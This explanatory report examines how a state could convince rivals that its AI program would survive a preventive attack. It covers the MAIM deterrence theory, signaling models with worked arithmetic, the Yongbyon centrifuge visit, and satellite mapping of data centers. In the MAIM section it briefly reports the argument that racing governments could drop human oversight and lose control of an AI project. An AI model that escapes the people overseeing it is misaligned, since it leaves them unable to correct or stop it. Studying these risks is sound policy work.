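# What resilience a national AI program could credibly reveal

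## Why would a state want rivals to know that its AI program could survive an attack?

A national AI program consists of the firms, laboratories, data centers, chips, models and staff through which a country develops frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Private companies own most of the American program, while the Chinese program answers more directly to the state. Since 2025, a small body of international security research has addressed whether one country might attack another's program to stop it from pulling ahead, and how the country at risk could discourage an attack. One way is resilience, the ability of a program to keep working, or resume soon, after an attacker damages part of it. Attacking a resilient program gains little, but this discourages only governments that know the program is resilient. Much of what makes a program resilient, such as spare copies, spare capacity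 and rehearsed procedures, is out of sight on private premises. A state that wants to deter attacks this way therefore has to show rivals something they cannot easily see and have good reason to doubt.

### What there is to lose

Compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI models, is the most visible part of a program and usually the most expensive. It consists mostly of specialized chips in data centers. A country that lost a large share of it would have to stop or shrink its training runs. It would also have to choose between research and paying customers, since both use much the same hardware.

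Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them can take months of computing, yet the finished file is small enough to copy cheaply. Losing one copy therefore costs next to nothing, while losing every copy would force the developer to pay for the whole training run again. Developers protect an unfinished model by saving checkpoints, states of the run from which training can resume, so that a crash costs them only the work done since the last one. (Theft is a different kind of loss. A thief leaves the owner's copy in place and takes the secrecy.)

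Code and data are also easy to copy, but a developer without backups would need a long time to rewrite the code and collect the data again. Staff expertise is harder to back up, because researchers and engineers know a lot that nobody has written down, such as why an earlier run failed or how to keep a huge cluster of chips working together. A program that lost a key team could keep all its chips and files and still make slow progress.

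All of this depends on chip supply and electric power. Without new chips, existing data centers would keep running, but over time the program could not expand or replace damaged machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that Taiwan, whose status is in dispute, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A power cut stops a data center at once, but if the chips are unharmed, work resumes when the electricity does.

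These parts depend on one another. Extra copies of a model's weights are of little use without machines to run them, and a spare data center is of little use without power. The whole program's resilience is therefore closer to that of its weakest necessary part than to the average of all its parts, which makes it much harder to demonstrate than the resilience of any single part.

### Why anyone would attack

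A preventive attack is force, sabotage or a cyber operation meant to stop a rival from becoming more powerful. The attacker acts because it expects to be worse off later, whether or not the rival is planning an attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND, includes a chapter by the political scientist Karl Mueller on averting such attacks against AI. Mueller observes that states have already used or considered nearly all the relevant methods against other countries' nuclear programs.

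Mueller defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does a broad range of complex tasks better or more efficiently than humans and can improve itself. He lists four powers that its advocates have attributed to it: offensive military and cyber capabilities that nobody else could withstand, defenses good enough to stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's political system. Mueller does not endorse these claims, but he argues that leaders act on what they believe, and a government that believed even half of them about a rival's program might think its own survival was at stake.

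Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework for judging when such beliefs would lead to war. A later version carries the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables on which it turns:

- the character of the expected shift in the balance of power
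- how effective the available preventive strategies would be
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either as war or as extortion once the rival is stronger

On this account, the pressure is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to gamble. Clark describes the opposite case, in which AI systems that improve their own successors could change the military balance very quickly, which would make waiting look dangerous.

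Resilience mainly makes an attack less effective. The rival fears the future as much as before, but can do less about it by force. If reaching AGI requires ever larger concentrations of computing, Burdette and Demelash recommend investing in "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

After working through three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely overall, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The more dangerous moment would come when one country already has AGI and another is about to get it, whereas the usual picture is of a laggard attacking the leader. If they are right, the state in second place may have the most to gain from showing rivals its resilience, though it will probably also have fewer chips and sites to show.

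There are other reasons to doubt that a large attack is coming. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes in discussing strikes on data centers. The same paper suggests that preventive war may be less likely if policymakers complacently dismiss the more extreme forecasts as science fiction. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let American firms pioneer the technology, then follow quickly and use the results more effectively. In that case espionage would serve them better than sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear sceptical that today's language models will scale to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI well beyond human ability.

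These considerations all weigh more heavily against an open strike than against quiet sabotage, because a small, deniable operation carries little risk of nuclear escalation and a government could order one without being sure that AGI was near.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang used this danger as the basis for a theory of stability called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that AI able to fully automate AI research might squeeze a decade of progress into a year, and that a government in a race might drop human oversight because humans would slow the work down. A rival would fear that the project's owner could succeed and dominate everyone else, or lose control of the project and harm other countries as well as its own.

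Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states that understand this will each sabotage a rival's project before it gets that far, using methods that range from covert cyber operations to physical strikes. Since each side expects this of the other, neither should make an all-out bid for dominance. They present this both as a description of the AI powers' current situation and as something policy should strengthen. Deterrence is one of three pillars of their wider strategy, along with competitiveness and nonproliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities out of the hands of rogue actors).

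The theory requires that rivals be able to see a dangerous project coming and stop it. IAPS gives reasons to think that China could follow American work closely, because it has advanced espionage and analysis and American developers probably lack the security to keep it out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND analyst, disputes both conditions. It argues that intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war is hard to imagine, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to act. It also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

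That last objection is a claim about resilience, and whether it holds depends on the program. MAIM's threat is hollow against a program with hundreds of sites that can do each other's work, but real against one whose frontier work depends on two or three irreplaceable sites, however many lesser data centers the country has. A state that displays its resilience is in effect telling rivals that MAIM will not work against it, and analysts disagree about whether that would calm or alarm them.

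### Protecting, threatening, reassuring

Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, or limits its effects if it comes anyway. "Threaten and respond" makes an attack look too harmful to the attacker because of the retaliation that would follow. "Reassure and reward" makes the peaceful status quo more attractive, so the rival has less reason to attack.

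Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, so a state that expects its sabotage to stay hidden has little to fear from threats. The attacker must also believe that punishment will come, and a threat to punish a massive strike is easier to make believable than a threat to punish a limited or ambiguous one. Reassurance is difficult because foreign audiences tend to pick out whatever fits their existing suspicions, and promises of good behavior can lapse. A state could try to reassure rivals by deliberately leaving its own AI infrastructure open to attack as a pledge. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily do this, because its AI sector is large and redundant and private firms own most of it.

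Mueller treats resilience as part of the protective approach, along with active defenses, concealment and the hardening of sites. By resilience he means redundancy, including redundancy among allies, and reconstitution, the ability to rebuild lost capacity after an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) later put a more resilient AI ecosystem near the center of a proposed American policy for avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. Resilience can discourage an attack by making it look unlikely to achieve its aim, a mechanism theorists call deterrence by denial.

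Protective measures are attractive because they mostly don't depend on threats or promises. Once a government has built a second site, a would-be attacker has to take it into account, and nobody has to wonder whether the defender will keep its word. However, the defender has to duplicate investment and accept slower work up front, and private firms may resist paying. Partial protection may also help very little, because an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains.

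Mueller adds in a footnote that denial still depends on attack being costly. When an attack costs little, a state has little reason not to try it even if the chance of success is tiny, and some ways of attacking an AI program would cost very little. Let *p* be the chance that an attack works, *B* the value to the attacker of the delay it would cause, and *C* the cost of trying, including the risk of exposure and reprisal. Leaving aside the appeal of peace, the attack is worth making when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. Suppose the delay is worth 100 and the operation costs 20. If the defender's precautions cut the chance of success from one half to one tenth, the expected gain falls from 50 to 10 and the attack is no longer worth making. If the operation costs only 1, the attack is still worth making after the same precautions, because the expected gain of 10 exceeds the cost.

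So a display of resilience should do most to deter large, open strikes, which fear of retaliation already discourages, and least to deter low-risk sabotage. But a program that recovers in days lowers *B* as well as *p*, because a preventive attacker is trying to gain time. A defender that can trace attacks to their source also raises *C*, which is one reason Mueller regards better attribution as plainly desirable, and resilience deters more when combined with it.

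The attacker bases its decision on its estimates of these quantities. A backup is equally useful after an attack whether or not the rival knew about it, but it can deter the attack only if the rival believes it exists and would work. A state with a resilient program therefore has reason to reveal that resilience. A state with a fragile program has the same reason to appear resilient, so a resilient state must also make its claims believable.

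### The hall at Yongbyon

The closest thing to a model case comes from North Korea. In November 2010 officials there took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, into a building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. He had expected at most a few small groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. From a viewing area he saw well over a thousand in long rows, and then a modern control room.

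Hecker's hosts told him that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges, and that they were running and making low-enriched uranium to fuel a power reactor. He could see that the installation was large and well made, but on a short visit he could not confirm that the centrifuges were running or how far they were enriching the uranium. The level of enrichment mattered because a plant of this kind can be reconfigured to produce material for bombs.

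The hall he saw was most important as evidence that North Korea had others. North Korea had expelled international inspectors from Yongbyon in April 2009, and the hall had appeared since then. Outside experts doubted that any country could install so many centrifuges in about a year and a half without first building and testing them elsewhere. A government that had thought of the North Korean program as a single complex now had to assume that destroying Yongbyon would leave some of the enrichment work intact.

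It is unknown whether officials in Pyongyang meant to convey this; they may have wanted recognition or a better bargaining position. The visit is still instructive because each part of the message had a different kind of support. Hecker had the expertise to confirm that the hall existed and to judge its quality, but he had only his hosts' word for its output, and the existence of hidden sites was inferred from how long such facilities take to build. An AI program would need to show something different. Rivals already know that the United States and China have large data centers, so they would learn little from a tour of one about whether the others could take over its work.

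A state that wanted rivals to see its AI program as hard to stop would have four claims to make:

- Its data centers are dispersed over so many sites that an attack could not destroy enough of them to matter.
- Copies of its model weights would survive the loss of any place that holds them.
- It can carry on training when a site goes down, because it practises distributed training, the training of one model on chips at several separate sites.
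- It could replace what it lost, from chips and buildings to power and people, quickly enough that an attack would buy the attacker little time.

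## What makes a claim of resilience believable?

A government with a fragile program would like rivals to believe all four of those claims, and it has more to lose than a resilient one if they don't. A rival therefore learns something from a statement, a building or a test only if a fragile program would have been less likely to produce it. Economists and international relations scholars call this the problem of signaling, in which one party knows a fact about itself and has reasons to mislead another that must act without knowing it. A state with a resilient program can try to convince a rival by talking, spending money in ways a fragile program would not copy, or supplying evidence the rival can check.

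### The rival's arithmetic

Suppose a rival values each month of delay to the program at 1, and the harm it would suffer from attacking, including the risk of reprisal, at 12. An attack would delay a resilient program by 3 months and a fragile one by 24. Real governments have no figures this precise, but the example shows how much evidence a rival would need. The rival would attack a program it knew was fragile, since the delay would be worth 24, but not one it knew was resilient, since the delay would be worth only 3.

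Suppose, though, that the rival cannot tell whether the program is resilient and considers both possibilities equally likely. The expected delay is then 13.5 months, the average of 3 and 24, so the rival attacks. If the program is in fact resilient, the attack leaves both sides worse off. The rival holds back only if it thinks the probability that the program is resilient is above 4/7, or about 57%, where the expected delay falls below 12 months.

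An official statement that the program is resilient does not persuade a rival, because a government with a fragile program would say the same thing. The rival still expects a delay of 13.5 months and still attacks.

Suppose the government stages a display that every resilient program could manage but only some fragile ones could. If there were 100 programs, 50 of each kind, and half of the fragile ones could stage the display, the rival would see 75 displays, 50 of them from resilient programs. The expected delay for a program that staged the display would be 10 months, so the rival would hold back. The expected delay rises with the share of fragile programs that can imitate the display, and reaches 12 months when that share is 75%. The display deters the rival if the share is lower.

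This is a lenient standard, and the reason is that the rival started out close to the break-even point. If it thought only one program in five was resilient, the limit would fall to about 19%, and at one in twenty it would be about 4%. In general, let *q* be the rival's confidence before the display, *C* the cost of the attack, and *R* and *F* the value to the rival of the delays that a resilient and a fragile program would suffer. The display deters when the share of fragile programs able to stage it is below

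*q* / (1 − *q*) × (*C* − *R*) / (*F* − *C*)

With the numbers above, the second fraction is 9/12, or 0.75. The same display can therefore deter a rival that already thinks the program is probably resilient and fail to deter a sceptical one. Raising the cost of the attack to 14 would also deter the evenly divided rival, even without a display.

The formula assumes that every resilient program could stage the display. If only half could, the limit would also halve, to 37.5% at even odds. A very demanding test is therefore good only if it is much harder for fragile programs than for resilient ones.

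### Claims that cost nothing

Theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. A sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message can still be informative, but only roughly, because the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into bands and reports which band the true one falls in.

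How much a sender can credibly communicate depends on how closely its interests match the receiver's. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a sender can reveal everything if the two have the same interests, but its messages convey no information if their interests are directly opposed.

A claim of resilience falls between these cases. A resilient program and its rival have a common interest, since the rival would waste its money by attacking, but a fragile program's interest is opposed to the rival's. Because both kinds of program can make the same claim, the rival can't rely on it even when it is true. Claiming only a rough band of resilience doesn't help, because every program would claim the top band.

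*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives a reason not to dismiss talk altogether. In its model, a state that feels threatened can build arms, look for new allies or strike first. An adversary's cheap talk can therefore change beliefs about its intentions, because a hostile statement may provoke reactions that a state without hostile aims would rather avoid. A claim of resilience provokes much less reaction, unless rivals take it as a sign of something worse, so a bluffer has little reason not to make one.

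In *Demonstrating Restraint*, AI policy researchers Patell and Guest (2026) take a similar middle position on diplomacy between AI powers. They treat private assurances as a textbook case of cheap talk, and as weak evidence when the stakes are high. But they think consistent statements over a long period are noisy evidence, and that diplomacy gives states a way to negotiate and monitor stronger measures.

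Statements also differ in the penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economic theory paper, describes a continuum from lying without penalty to being unable to lie. An AI company may face lawsuits if it falsely tells investors or large customers that it can survive the loss of a data center, while a diplomat who tells a rival the same thing does not. What companies tell their customers may therefore be better evidence than what their government tells its adversaries, provided the companies are specific enough that a lie could be detected.

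### Costs as evidence

A costly signal is an act that would be too costly for a state without the claimed quality to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways in which leaders use cost to show that they care about an issue. They can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that their citizens will punish them for breaking. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, though he found it puzzling that this logic does not seem to work in all real cases.

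Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's pair rests on two questions, whether the state bears the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what it does afterwards. Combining the answers gives four kinds of cost. Quek's examples concern threats of war, and the last column of the table gives possible equivalents for an AI program.

| Kind of cost | How the state pays | Example from international politics | Possible counterpart for AI |
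|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Building a spare data center |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Guarding and running that base every year | Keeping spare chips idle every year |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters would punish a leader for breaking | A contract to compensate customers if the loss of a site interrupts service |
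| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by carrying out the threat | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses in a war | A stock of replacement parts, which reduces losses in an attack |

Most real signals involve several kinds of cost. Quek reports that building storage for American nuclear weapons at European airbases cost $384 million in total, and estimates that maintaining one such base costs about $260 million a year. An observer who counted only construction would miss much of the commitment.

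Patell and Guest apply the four kinds of cost to a different claim, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. In their model, sunk costs fail to make this claim believable. An aggressive state wants to avoid a preventive attack even more than a restrained one does, because it expects to gain more once it has the technology. It would therefore pay any sum that a restrained state would pay to look harmless. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

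The same problem arises for resilience. Suppose, in the example, that a month of delay is worth 1 to the defender as well. Preventing the attack then saves a resilient program 3 and a fragile one 24. The resilient program would pay at most 3 for a signal that prevented the attack, and the fragile one would pay that too, so spending alone can't prove resilience. A signal separates the two completely only if it costs the resilient program less than 3 and the fragile one more than 24. That is likely only if the fragile program lacks something that money can't quickly buy.

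A spare data center can still be good evidence, since a fragile program that built one and could run its work there would become less fragile. The rival worries about cheaper imitations, such as a building without enough power or a hall of chips that has never taken over work from another site. It can't tell these from a working backup by the construction budget, so it has to find out what the site can do.

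Tying hands has a different weakness. A company that promises compensation after an attack pays nothing if its bluff deters the attack. The promise is more informative if it also covers storms, fires and equipment failures, which happen whether or not the bluff works. A fragile program would then have to pay out repeatedly, much as a manufacturer of poor goods loses money by offering a warranty.

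It is also unclear whether observers read these signals correctly. In December 2017 Quek ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over disputed territory. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when low. The participants were ordinary Americans judging an imaginary threat, though Quek cites other work in which a group of very senior decision-makers responded to costly signals much like the public. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players with more at stake were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were just as likely to give way whether or not they had seen the signal. If intelligence analysts behave in the same way, a state could send a costly, informative signal and gain nothing from it.

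### Evidence that a rival can check

With verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) founded this line of theory with models of sellers who know more than their buyers. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable to the product.

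Their reasoning leads to a surprising result, which economists call unraveling. Suppose four programs would need 3, 9, 15 and 24 months to recover from an attack, and each could prove its own figure. A rival that knew only this list would expect 12.75 months from a program that stayed silent. The 3-month program gains by proving its figure. Once it has, the average among the silent programs rises to 16, so the 9-month program gains by proving its figure as well. The average is now 19.5, and the 15-month program would look better by speaking up too. The 24-month program is left alone in its silence, which gives it away. (When the rival's only decision is whether to launch an attack costing 12, the process can stop earlier, since the 15-month program invites an attack whether or not it discloses.)

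However, a rival cannot treat every country that publishes no evidence as fragile, because it may not know whether the country has any evidence to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that under this uncertainty a company manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. AI programs have many innocent reasons for silence. The companies may never have run the relevant test, a customer contract may forbid publishing the result, or the government may have classified it.

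Silence should count more against a program when a larger share of resilient programs could have proved their resilience. In the earlier example, half of the 100 programs are resilient. Suppose fragile programs cannot fake the proof. If half the resilient programs supply it, only a third of the silent programs are resilient, and the expected delay from attacking a silent one is 17 months. If only a tenth supply it, the expected delay is about 14 months, close to the rival's initial estimate of 13.5.

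A custom of publishing proof could hurt a program that rivals already believe is resilient, if that program publishes none. A rival that was 60% sure of a program's resilience would expect an attack to delay it by 11.4 months, and would hold back. If half of all resilient programs then began publishing proof, the rival would be only 43% sure of one that did not, would expect a delay of 15 months, and would attack. States that have resilient programs but are bad at documenting them might prefer that the custom never start.

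### Why abilities are easier to prove than intentions

Patell and Guest are trying to establish a country's intentions, and they identify two difficulties that are especially serious for AI. First, power shifts, so a country's behavior under today's constraints may be a poor guide to how it would behave with an overwhelming advantage. Penalties that seem large now could be trivial to a country made rich by AI. Second, intentions change. Governments lose elections, officials can be replaced, and a leader who sincerely means no harm today may think differently once dominance is within reach.

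Resilience is an ability, and a state can demonstrate an ability by using it. If engineers switch off a large data center and the work continues elsewhere, the program was able to withstand that loss on that day, whatever its government intends. Good behavior does not prove peaceful intentions in the same way, because an aggressive state that is waiting for an opportunity will also behave well. A demonstration also avoids the sunk-cost problem, because the leaders of a fragile program cannot make it pass a test just by wanting it to.

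A rival can also believe a claim of resilience without seeing the whole program. To trust a promise of restraint, it would have to rule out secret AI systems, and Patell and Guest note that this might require intrusive tracking of a country's compute. When the claim is about resilience, any systems the state has hidden only make the program harder to stop. If five working backups are enough to make an attack pointless, a rival that has seen them does not need to know whether there is a sixth.

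Abilities change, however. A program that triples its computing without adding to its backups may fail a test it passed two years earlier, and experienced staff leave. Evidence of resilience therefore loses value over time, faster in a program that is growing quickly, and a state would have to renew it. Resilience also still depends partly on intention, because a company with enough spare capacity to restart a training run may decide after an attack to keep serving its paying customers instead.

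### When showing a capability destroys it

Military planners can also lose a capability by proving they have it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines what it calls clandestine capabilities, which work only as long as the adversary doesn't understand them. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of interfering with the enemy's missiles may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw that the method exploits.

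Green and Long describe three unsatisfactory options. A state that hides the capability gets no deterrence from it. A state that announces it without proof is unlikely to be believed. A state that proves it may teach the adversary how to defeat it. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would respond, for instance by making the submarines quieter. When a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets did respond, and the Americans needed years to regain part of their lost tracking ability.

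They advise weighing how unusual a capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it when deciding whether to reveal it. They cite an alleged American program of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet command systems, which officials kept hidden because the Soviets could have repaired the weakness fairly easily. By contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic. Other sources could provide similar intelligence, and Soviet air defense forces were slow to change their procedures.

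In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long reach a similar conclusion about long peacetime rivalries. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the adversary might struggle to respond. A published exchange about the article, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), concerns a further risk, the spread of the technology.

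Most forms of resilience, like the tank, remain useful after a rival learns about them. If a company keeps copies of a model in several well-guarded places, an attacker who knows they exist would still have to reach them all. Spare capacity and trained repair crews are similar. The exception is anything that is safe only because nobody knows where it is. Revealing the location of a hidden backup removes that protection, and if it was the only backup, the program loses the resilience it was trying to show. On Green and Long's reasoning, a state could reveal one backup out of many without losing much, particularly if the rival would need years to find a way to attack them all at once.

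A program can usually show part of its resilience and keep the rest secret. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) distinguishes a capability, which is the ability to do something, from the equipment used to do it. A navy can demonstrate that it can hit ships at a certain range without publishing the missile's technical data. Similarly, an AI program might show how quickly its work resumes after a shutdown without showing which machines took over or how the software moved the work.

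Holmes also warns against relying on appearances. Late in the Cold War, Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while the American ships had better weapons hidden in their hulls. Holmes's second warning is that a weapon so secret that its crew never practises with it is likely to disappoint in use. An emergency plan that a company never rehearses, for fear that someone might watch, is likely to disappoint for the same reason.

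### Four tests

A display that covers only some of a program's parts can also mislead, because resilience depends mainly on the weakest necessary part. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 programs are fragile. Suppose 40 of those have their weakness in a part that the display does not cover. All 40 could stage the display honestly. That is 80% of the fragile programs, above the limit of 75%, so the rival still attacks. If only 25 had their weakness elsewhere, the display would deter. A careful rival will lean toward the higher number, since a government that can choose what to show will choose its strongest part.

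Four questions follow, and they apply to each of the claims that a state might make about its AI program:

1. Can the rival check it? The rival needs to observe the evidence itself or get it from a source that the displaying state does not control. It also needs to know how old the evidence is.
2. Could a fragile program stage it? The answer is a matter of degree, and how low the share must be depends on how resilient the rival thought the program was to begin with.
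3. Does showing it weaken it? Evidence about redundancy usually does little harm, while evidence about hiding places can destroy what it proves.
4. Does it cover the weakest part of the program? If not, the rival has to estimate how likely it is that the weakness lies in the part it has not seen.

A test that does well on one of these questions can do badly on another. A rival would learn most by choosing which site to shut down and watching the engineers recover. Such a test would be hard to fake and easy to check, but the rival would also learn a good deal about how to attack the program, which is why inspection arrangements matter. An exercise that the state designs and announces gives away less, but the state can leave out the site it is most worried about.

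## Can a state show that its data centers are too dispersed to destroy?

Of the four claims, dispersal is the easiest for a rival to check without help, because large data centers are hard to hide. A leading site takes a year or more to build, draws as much power as a small city, and needs heavy cooling and electrical equipment, much of it outdoors. Researchers without access to classified information already map these sites, and a government with satellites and spies can presumably do better.

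### What outsiders can see

*Methodology*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the fullest public account of how to find data centers and estimate their size. Epoch AI's analysts start from news reports, company announcements and older databases, then buy or order satellite images. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units (usually with visible fans), rows of backup generators, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. A series of images shows when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished the work.

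Cooling equipment is also the main clue to size. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. The analysts count the units, measure the fans and apply a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

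IT power is the power available to the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google data center, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

Most estimates are rougher. In theory the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch had tuned the model on some of the same data, so the model is probably less accurate than that range suggests. Epoch calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 360 and 700 MW. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch's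 analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a building much too small to use that much.

Documents help catch such errors. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often publish the applications, which may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. For one large campus, Epoch had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147.

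Company statements are less dependable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in the United States, and found inconsistencies. A rival would therefore do better to rely on its own imagery than on company announcements.

Images sometimes show whether a building is in use. Analysts at Epoch AI noticed colored streaks on some cooling fans in a picture of a Huawei data center in China, a sign that the fans were turning. Since the building was also structurally complete, they concluded that it was operating.

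### What the pictures leave out

Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch usually infers their type from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It then estimates their number by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. This total is typically 1.74 times the chip's own power, so a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each, or 82,000 that draw 700 watts.

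A wrong guess about the type of chip matters even more for computing capacity than for the count. Analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the Chinese site 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The American site with the most compute has about 5.6 times the power but almost 14 times the compute, because its chips perform much more computation per watt. An analyst who saw only the cooling equipment and assumed the same chips at both sites would overestimate the Chinese site's relative compute by a factor of about 2.5.

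Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that the images cannot show hardware indoors, but says they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are compatible when assessing a claim of dispersal, because a rival mainly wants to know how many large sites there are and roughly how they compare.

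Who uses a site is often secret too, because AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies under unpublished contracts. A picture of two data centers also cannot show whether one could take over from the other. That depends on the chips and software at each, the network between them, the second site's spare capacity and whether its staff have practised the switch. Epoch AI warns that even the buildings of a single site may not share a network. It defines a site as a group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with the same hardware owner or operator.

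Some data centers go unnoticed. Those under 100 MW could together hold a good deal of compute, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though one can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Coverage also varies between countries, partly because of local practices. Chinese substations are often indoors, for example, and permit records vary in detail. Outsiders can therefore check the dispersal of American data centers more easily than that of Chinese ones, although the United States has made no special effort to display it.

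### How concentrated the compute is

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centers worldwide with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. The five largest, four in the United States and one in Malaysia, had 3.9 GW, or 26% of the total. Five American states had 36 of the 96 sites. Many newer sites are close to major power infrastructure and fiber networks, so sites that look separate on a map may depend on the same power or fiber lines.

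Counting sites overstates dispersal when some are much bigger than others. One solution, which economists use for market shares, is to square each share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal shares that would be just as concentrated. A program with half its compute at one site and the rest spread evenly over 99 others has 100 sites but scores about 4. The 96 sites on Epoch's list would score 49 if the 91 smaller ones were all the same size. Their sizes vary widely, so the true score is lower.

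If two estimates are right, the largest site's share of the world's AI compute has stayed roughly constant despite the growth of giant campuses. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the same annual growth for the world's total AI compute since 2022.

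The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Sites with the same owner may run the same software and rely on the same specialists, so a fault or an intrusion can affect several of them however far apart they are.

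A rival worried about frontier AI also has to work out which of these sites matter to it. Epoch AI points out that a large part of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading developers. So frontier work is more concentrated than a country's AI compute as a whole, but a government could in principle give its developers other companies' machines after an attack.

It is much less clear how concentrated Chinese compute is. None of the five largest sites on Epoch's list is in China. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report of a planned site of about one gigawatt for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. The site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, but DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. If such sites are built, Chinese compute will become easier to see and possibly more concentrated.

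Much of China's current compute may be in places that outsiders have not found. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without some scheme for identifying customers, and expresses hope that officials secretly have a credible estimate.

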